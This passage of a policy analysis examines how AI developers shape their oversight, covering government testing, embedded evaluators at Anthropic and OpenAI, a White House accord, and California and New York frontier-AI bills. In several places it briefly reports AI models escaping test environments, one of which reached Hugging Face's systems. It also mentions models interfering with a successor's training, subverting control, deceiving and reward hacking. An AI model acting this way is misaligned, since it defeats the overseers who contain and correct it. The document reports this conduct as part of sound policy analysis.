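Complaints continued after the agreements. In April 2026 the newsletter Transformer criticized government testing in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, which is too late because a company may use a model internally long before then, and a badly behaved model could interfere with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't assess by testing the model alone.

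Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But it cites a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as an example. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final checkpoint could have caught it.

### CAISSI in 2026

The American centre became less open in 2026. Chris Fall resigned as its director in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The centre has had no permanent head since, and the director of NIST, its parent institute, is also its acting director.

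By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics cited by ABC News fear that the White House might politicise the centre's findings, or that the findings might be softened or buried to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

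The known facts suggest political control more than industry capture. The request for informal reporting came from within government and would give the White House more influence over the centre. Nobody has produced evidence that a developer wanted Fall to leave or asked the centre to stop publishing. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is hard to reconcile with a campaign to shut it down. That request doesn't prove good intentions, because a developer might welcome a federal tester that can't block a release. The rejection of Collin Burns as director, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic, also suggests that politicians were willing to act against a leading developer.

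The silence may also be due to limited capacity. An office with a small budget, several recent departures and no permanent head could struggle to finish reports even if everyone wanted to publish them.

Political control can still benefit developers. If the White House held back a bad result to make American companies look good, the developer would gain without asking for anything. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture wouldn't cover this, because the industry neither intended nor caused it, but the public still wouldn't learn the result.

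A list of the unpublished reports would help distinguish these explanations. If the centre had withheld reports on American models but released similar ones on Chinese models, national favouritism would be likely. If it had withheld only those on companies friendly with the president, political favouritism would be more likely. A record showing that a developer asked the centre to withhold a particular report before the centre decided to do so would be evidence of capture. Informal reporting makes such evidence harder to find, since a phone call may leave no record of the request.

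### The Super Intelligence accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking.
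2. An internal team to check that those controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee this work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The two-page document says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. It creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

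The fourth layer could make it harder for executives to ignore a bad finding, because the finding would have gone to the directors. But none of the four layers gives CAISSI a role, and an auditor independent of a company's management can still depend on the company for fees. The regular meetings also risk letting six large companies write standards that suit them and that smaller developers will later have to follow.

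Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules before the accord, so the accord isn't evidence that the companies talked him out of them. It came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Those companies might have offered a voluntary pact to avoid a law, or accepted a pact because the president wanted one. Drafts showing who proposed each clause would help settle which explanation is right.

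### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in a September 2026 essay. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

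Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture for embedded evaluation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

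The redaction terms were soon tested in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

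That reason is plausible, because evidence about which research methods work best would be valuable to a competitor. But the redactions were a serious loss for readers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts who might have read it differently couldn't see it. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

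Altman promised similar access at OpenAI in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

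Apollo Research's team will look for signs that models try to subvert attempts to control them or their successors. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of models, and may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrower job of checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended).

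| Evaluator | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Similar to an employee's | No company veto, but narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Agreed areas of training, testing and internal use | Public reports, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Findings for OpenAI and the public, on the same terms |
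| Resident bank examiner | Continuing | Legal right to the bank's records | Findings mostly confidential |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) makes the same criticism but praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. OpenAI says the pilot fulfils its commitments under the White House accord. That may be true, because the accord asks only for an independent evaluator, which is less than Altman promised.

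### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Similar ties between bankers and officials led Kwak to worry about cultural capture.

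Gyges is right about authority. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank can't make them leave. Their agencies can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. A senior examiner also has to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined.

Research on banks suggests that close supervision by such officials can reduce risk. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which supervisors watch more closely, with banks of similar size that were not among the largest in their own districts. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is encouraging for embedding, but those supervisors had legal powers, so the benefit may not carry over to METR.

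The supervisor's willingness to be strict also matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors. Since the banks were the same, the difference probably came from the supervisors.

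Supervisors can also find problems but fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. METR lacks the authority those supervisors had, so it can't force Anthropic to fix the problems it finds.

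METR has one advantage over a bank examiner because it can publish its findings. Bank examiners' findings mostly stay confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run on the bank. If METR reported a serious danger, customers, legislators and journalists could put pressure on Anthropic. That pressure is weaker than a legal order, and it depends on the redactions leaving enough detail for outsiders to understand the danger.

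### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's objections

Developers are also proposing how to measure the capabilities that an overseer might limit. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Passing each limit would require a company to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

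perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. In practice, models split text into pieces that can be shorter than words, and companies split it differently, so their figures need adjusting before anyone can compare them.

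Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

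Each company may prefer a measure that suits how it builds models, though nothing in the exchange shows that either chose its position for that reason. The dispute is useful to governments because a rival with the necessary expertise has pointed out weaknesses that officials might have missed. Mowshowitz had already called OpenAI's release of its perplexity data an "excellent sign".

Officials would depend less on this kind of argument if they could check the figures. A public tester could measure a model's perplexity on secret text that no developer had trained on, but it would need the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text. It could then compare perplexity with the results of its own hacking or biology tests to see whether perplexity failed to reflect dangerous abilities.

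### The evidence businesses put on the public record

Companies can also supply expertise openly, by commenting on proposed rules. But in the 2,664 comments that Tran and colleagues studied, businesses cited less than universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations. Only individuals cited less. At equal length, comments from government bodies had about 2.2 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from trade associations had about 1.7 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites, and the expected number of research articles in their comments was 83% lower.

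In this part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Only ten of the 38 were businesses, and thirteen were civil society groups. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities. The figure for businesses is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a question for further study.

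The study has several limits:

- It can't show whether the citations influenced officials, and many of the proposals have not led to a regulation.
- It doesn't identify what was on the cited websites, which could include a developer's own technical reports.
- It covers only proposals and requests for information that led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.
- It leaves out comments shorter than two pages, which made up 10,452 of the 13,698 collected.

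The larger problem for a testing institute is that public comments rarely contain the evidence it most needs. A company is unlikely to include an unreleased model's test results or a description of its security weaknesses. Overseers can therefore depend heavily on what companies share privately, even when the companies' public comments cite little evidence.

### Powers and capacity that would reduce dependence

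The most direct remedy is a legal right to test. A law could require developers above a certain size to give a public body access to their most capable models, including those they use only internally, for a minimum number of weeks. It could also entitle the testers to see the unedited chain of thought and turn off safeguards. The institute could then publish a harsh report without worrying that the developer would withhold its next model. The European Commission already has some powers of this kind, though it needs enough skilled staff to use them well.

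Compulsory access could make developers less forthcoming. Engineers who now explain their model freely might leave that to lawyers, who would hand over only what the law required. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting a legal minimum and letting companies and testers agree on more access.

A duty to publish would address CAISI's failure to release test results, which a legal right to access models would not have prevented. Congress could require the centre to publish a summary of every test within, say, 90 days, and to mark and explain any redactions. It could also give the director a fixed term and require a written record of any instruction from the White House or request from a developer. These measures would not stop a determined president from replacing the director, but they would leave evidence of interference.

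Testers also need money that no developer can cut. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times CAISSI's annual budget. A government could raise a similar sum with a compulsory levy on developers. If their combined annual revenue were $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year. American banks pay fees that fund one of their main federal regulators. A levy differs from Anthropic's contract with Accenture and from the developer-paid evaluators in Anthropic's draft federal bill, as long as developers can't choose their evaluators or reduce their payments after a bad report.

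Money and access will not help much if the tests are poor. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of testing and the evaluators' independence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A public institute could build that expertise by studying openly downloadable models on its own computers, without a time limit or a developer's permission. It would still need access to closed frontier models, but it could better judge whether a company's objection to a test was sound.

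## Who changed the California and New York frontier-AI bills?

Three state bills offer better evidence of influence than lobbying totals or job moves, because anyone can compare each bill's dated drafts with the letters companies sent while legislators were revising it. California's SB 1047 failed in 2024, and SB 53 replaced it in 2025. New York then rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53.

### Anthropic's requests and SB 1047

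State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill began changing before Anthropic sent its list of requests. A comparison of early drafts on the legislative tracker LegiPlex shows that the bill at first exempted developers from most duties only if they could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, and that Wiener softened this standard to "reasonable assurance" that the model had none.

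The table starts with the June draft, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The middle column lists what Anthropic (2024) requested in a 23 July letter. The last column gives the text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which the California Legislature passed in late August.

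| Clause | June 2024 draft | Anthropic's request | As passed, then vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100m in computing costs | Let the state narrow the coverage later | Same thresholds, but the state could revise the number of operations |
| Adapted models | New duties at 3 × 10^25 operations | Add a minimum cost of $10m or 10% of the original model's cost | $10m minimum added |
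| Duties before release | Safety plan giving "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, and no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a plan, but let the company decide its content | Safety plan, "reasonable care" and the same ban |
| Audits | Certificate from an accredited auditor from 2028 | No specific request | Annual audit from 2026, but no certificate |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
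| Developers' fines | Up to 10% of development costs, then 30% | Before any harm, penalise only a missing or false plan or an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 10% of computing costs, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat |
| Liability | Damages after harm or an imminent threat | Consider the plan's quality when judging whether the company took reasonable care | Request adopted |
| New agency | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Abolish the division | Division abolished, board expanded to nine |

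Legislators adopted two of Anthropic's six main requests in full and two in part, and refused the other two. The two adopted in full were the liability clause and the deletion of a rule on uniform pricing for AI models and computing. Legislators abolished the Frontier Model Division but gave some of its powers to another agency. They restricted fines, but the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a company before anyone was hurt. They refused to drop customer checks by computing providers or to narrow whistleblower protections. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill was "halfway between" its own version and the original.

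Some of these amendments would have changed little at first. One was the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the minimum would have made no difference until computing prices fell by two-thirds. After that it would have spared smaller companies, so a developer trying to burden its rivals would have had little reason to ask for it.

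Restricting fines mattered more. Anthropic wanted the law to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of setting detailed rules for a young science. But this meant the state could not fine a developer for a careless release that hurt nobody and posed no imminent threat.

Anthropic clearly influenced the California bill. It sent its letter before the amendments, and Wiener said publicly that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff (2024), *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). But Anthropic gave detailed reasons that the bill's supporters could read and dispute, which is how companies should share expertise. It promised its support only if legislators made every change, which is an ordinary bargaining position.

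Other companies still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in August that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should make such rules. Meta said the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models. Google also objected, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against it. Members of Congress wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, acknowledging the amendments but still seeing "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). The state Senate nevertheless gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

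### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules applied regardless of whether a model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

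A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The objection about large models therefore probably doesn't explain the veto by itself. A more likely reason he signed SB 53 is that it left out the ban on risky releases, the duty to take reasonable care and the largest fines, all of which much of the industry had opposed.

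Newsom could reply that a narrow scope matters less in a law that mainly requires companies to publish information. He had also asked for more evidence in his veto message, and by 2025 he had a report from his own experts. The public record does not show which argument persuaded him to veto the first bill, or who made it.

### How SB 53 shrank in seven weeks

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In June, a report by Newsom's expert group, which Cuéllar helped lead before Anthropic hired him, recommended more disclosure by developers, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener added disclosure duties to the bill in early July, and a committee strengthened them on 16 July. Amendments of 5 September removed much of what the committee had added.

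The July text in the table comes from the privacy committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and includes the changes Wiener had agreed to make. The final text comes from the committee's September analysis, which attributes the cuts to an effort "to address opposition concerns". The trade groups in the last column are a coalition, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, that included the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta.

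| Clause | July 2025 | As enacted | Who had asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with full duties | Over 10^26 operations and $100m in revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $500m in revenue | No named company, and the trade groups opposed a test based on company size |
| Published safety plan | Described "in specific detail" | More general description | Trade groups |
| Catastrophe | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage, from an incident, scheme or course of conduct | Similar harm, but from a single incident | Trade groups |
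| Audits | Annual, from 2030 | None | Unnamed opponents |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Same deadlines, but fewer incidents count | Trade groups wanted clearer definitions |
| Maximum fine | $10m | $1m | Unnamed opponents |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney general | Legislature, after advice from a state department | Trade groups |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who deal with safety risks | Trade groups, and Anthropic in 2024 |
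| Risks from internal use of models | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state | Trade groups wanted more confidentiality |

One cut to incident reporting looks especially hard to justify. The July text required a developer to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, but the final law requires a report only if the access results in death or injury. A company could have its most capable model stolen and owe the state no report until someone was hurt. The trade groups had complained that the triggers for reporting were vague, but that complaint doesn't apply to the theft of a model.

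The trade groups also lost some arguments. They didn't get the minimum of 60 days they wanted for correcting violations before any penalty, or a clear statement that developers weren't responsible for models that others had substantially modified. They also argued that the law should depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, since a small company could build a dangerous model. The expert group had given a similar warning, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A large developer that wanted to burden its rivals would also oppose an exemption for small companies, but the legislature expanded the exemption.

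According to the privacy committee, the original $100 million threshold came from a proposal Anthropic published on 7 July. Anthropic was not on the committee's list of supporters in July but was by September. In its letter of support, Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed, and that a common legal standard would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. That would help Anthropic commercially, since it was already paying for safety work. But Anthropic also praised the exemption for smaller companies, which would keep the law from burdening most potential newcomers.

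The 15-day reporting deadline matches the one Anthropic unsuccessfully requested in 2024, though Wiener could have got the idea elsewhere. The final law also excludes contractors from its whistleblower protections, as Anthropic had wanted the year before. An outside tester who finds a serious danger therefore lacks the protection an employee would have.

Supporters of the narrower law have a reasonable argument for starting with disclosure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says this approach can build the evidence for later regulation without freezing a technology that is still changing. But this justifies dropping SB 1047's detailed safety duties better than it justifies hiding assessments or reducing incident reports, which leaves legislators with less evidence.

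### OpenAI's proposed exemption and its subpoenas

On 11 August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to accept companies' existing commitments as a way to comply with SB 53 (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI's summary, *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, recommends treating a developer as compliant if it has a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or has signed the EU's AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for meeting duties under the AI Act.

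OpenAI would have qualified for its own proposed exemption because it already had an agreement with the American institute and had announced that it would sign the European code. OpenAI said it proposed the exemption to avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules (PYMNTS). That is a sensible aim, but a private testing agreement with the federal government doesn't give Californians the public reports that SB 53 requires. The final law gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted by letting the state accept a federal standard in place of its own reporting rules, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict.

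Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit co-sponsor of SB 53, said the proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from important duties. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had not opposed the bill and had only commented on making it consistent with other standards (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Kwon may be right that OpenAI never formally opposed the bill, but the proposal would have weakened it considerably.

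While legislators were debating SB 53, OpenAI also sent subpoenas for documents to some of its critics. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that a sheriff's deputy delivered one to Calvin at home in August as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode, which had three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI over its nonprofit mission. Kwon said that subpoenas were normal in litigation and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was working with Encode, whose funding was not fully disclosed.

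This explains the questions about Musk better than it explains the other requests. OpenAI also asked for all documents about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI", according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, another nonprofit critical of OpenAI, said the company had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. If a competitor had been funding these groups, some of their political contacts might have been relevant. But the requests would also have shown OpenAI how its opponents organised, and answering them could cost a small nonprofit a lot of money. Encode avoided much of that cost because lawyers helped it for free.

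Calvin called the subpoenas an attempt to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". Encode said it had no funding from Musk, refused to hand over documents and kept working on SB 53. There is no sign that the subpoenas changed the bill's wording, but they may have discouraged other groups from criticising OpenAI.

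### How New York adopted California's text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. An industry-funded group later spent millions to defeat Bores in a congressional primary. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December on the condition that legislators later pass a chapter amendment, New York's term for a separate bill making agreed changes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates her signing of the amendment to 27 March 2026.

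| Clause | As passed in June 2025 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Based on computing costs above $100m | Over 10^26 operations, with full duties above $500m in revenue |
| Duties before release | Safety plan, and no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Published safety framework and transparency report |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
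| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10m | $1m |
| New agency | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

Neither version gives people harmed by a model a new right to sue its developer. The history of audits in RAISE is less clear. California's privacy committee listed annual audits among the bill's requirements in a July 2025 comparison but left them out of the same comparison in September. The final law doesn't require them.

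MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. Bores then negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text but kept some of New York's provisions. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) and *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) both report that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Neither identifies a company letter that requested the final wording.

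Hochul said she wanted a common standard for the leading technology states. Newsom had also called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. President Trump had signed his order against state AI laws earlier in December, so Hochul may have thought a law resembling California's would be easier to defend. She might have chosen the same text without any lobbying.

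Still, companies benefited in New York from cuts that industry groups had won in California, because New York copied the narrower California law after opponents had removed audits and reduced fines. New York also made a concession that the trade groups had failed to win in California. Hochul wrote in her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that a developer reporting an incident may explain how little it knows if an unrelated company had modified the model.

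New York's 72-hour deadline and new office are stricter than California's rules. Hochul's office announced them as part of the same compromise, which makes it harder to call the rewrite a simple industry victory. Industry influence on chapter amendments is hard to trace because the governor and sponsors negotiate them privately after the legislature has voted. California's committee, by contrast, published a list of its September cuts and summaries of the opposing letters.

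### A deleted phrase and a deleted audit

Two of California's 2025 changes show how Carpenter's test of capture works on a bill's text.

A change that looks technical narrowed the harms SB 53 covers. The July draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The trade groups called this contradictory and said it greatly expanded the bill. The final law counts only harm from a single incident. If criminals used a frontier model in three linked cyberattacks that each caused $400 million in damage, the July text could have counted them as one $1.2 billion catastrophe, but under the final law none would reach the $1 billion threshold. Legislators knew how to cover a series of attacks, since the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 had expressly included cyberattacks spread over "multiple related incidents".

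If the public interest is to prepare for large harms, including those that happen in stages, this change moved the law away from it. The trade groups asked for a narrower definition before legislators made the change, so they probably influenced it. But the case for capture is weak, because the change has a good defence. A developer has to plan in advance, and "course of conduct" might have required it to add together loosely connected harms over several years. The change also weakens the law only slightly in practice, because a developer that prepares for one enormous cyberattack will use many of the same safeguards against smaller ones.

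Removing the audits looks much more like a concession. Legislators deleted the requirement seven weeks after the privacy committee announced it. In July the committee had written that the bill's aims would "necessarily require third-party verification", and compared self-assessment by developers to students grading their own exams. The expert group had also recommended independent evaluation. The audits therefore had a clear public interest case, though evidence that they were expensive formalities could overturn it.

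The committee had already delayed mandatory audits until 2030 to address critics' objections that there were too few qualified auditors and no settled standards. Those objections therefore don't explain why legislators deleted the requirement instead of delaying it further or making it conditional on new standards.

The committee listed deleting the audit clause among the changes made to satisfy opponents, which suggests industry pressure, but it didn't say who demanded the deletion. The trade groups' July letter can't have been the source of the demand, because it responded to a draft that didn't yet have an audit clause. Attributing the deletion to OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic would require a later letter, an amendment proposed by a company or testimony from someone in the negotiations.

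Wiener could defend deleting the audit requirement as necessary to pass a law. Newsom had vetoed the last bill, and even without audits, a disclosure law does more than another vetoed bill. The deletion also did no immediate harm, because audits wouldn't have begun for more than four years and legislators could restore the requirement before then.

A dispute in February 2026 showed why audits might be useful. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. Calvin replied that the wording wasn't ambiguous. An independent auditor could have examined the evidence behind OpenAI's decision, though the attorney general would still have had to decide whether the company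 broke the law.

OpenAI later supported stronger rules. In August 2026 it asked California to add requirements for monitoring during training and tighter cybersecurity to SB 53, after one of its unreleased models escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems (Goryachev 2026). In September it endorsed bills that would require independent risk assessments and set standards for AI auditors, according to Nair (2026). This weakens the argument that independent checks were too burdensome for a large developer to accept, though it doesn't show what OpenAI wanted in 2025.

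The audit deletion therefore meets most of Carpenter's test. The public interest was explicit, the law moved away from it, and the legislature's analysts linked the change to opposition that came mainly from business groups. The evidence lacks a record of who asked for the deletion and what they told Wiener.

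## Who shaped the federal fight over state laws and frontier models?

Congress can override state AI laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and much of the AI industry has wanted it to do so since 2025. The industry would now have to accept more federal regulation in return. The first proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without creating any federal rules. The main bill of 2026 would override fewer state laws and subject the largest developers to audits, incident reporting and emergency orders.

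### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. The moratorium had several exceptions, and R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* notes that it was unclear whether it covered general laws that happened to affect AI. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, distinguishes a moratorium from ordinary preemption, in which a federal law replaces state laws. A moratorium only pauses the states' authority and doesn't require Congress to write a federal standard.

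The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. OpenAI had already asked the White House to shield companies from state laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* argued that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave regulation of the national market to Congress.

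There was also a public-interest argument for overriding state laws. According to an article in Lawfare, SB 1047 would have let California set the rules for the whole country, because many leading developers are based there. Voters in other states have no say in who governs California. But this argument supports a single national rule, which the moratorium didn't contain.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and many child-safety groups opposed the moratorium. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in the New York Times that the moratorium was too blunt. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a state senator complained that Congress itself had done almost nothing about AI, and cited a Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI.

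Supporters had put the moratorium in a budget bill to avoid needing 60 votes in the Senate. But everything in such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband grants. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with more exceptions. She abandoned the deal a day later and proposed removing the moratorium, which the Senate did on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

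### Does the defeat count against capture?

The moratorium had more support than the Senate vote showed, since even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. The earlier House vote is also a poor measure of support, because members were voting on a huge budget bill, which passed 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

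By Carpenter's standard, the moratorium was at most an attempt at capture, because policy didn't change. Companies did act, and they intended to stop states from regulating them. Someone who believes people need some protection from dangerous AI could argue that removing state rules without replacing them would have harmed the public, though a free-market economist might disagree.

The defeat is still stronger evidence against capture by developers than the failure of an ordinary bill, because this measure had passed one chamber and was part of a bill that Congress was almost certain to enact. As an invented example, suppose a captured Congress would reject such a measure 20% of the time and an independent one 60% of the time. The rejection would lower the probability of capture from 33% to about 14%.

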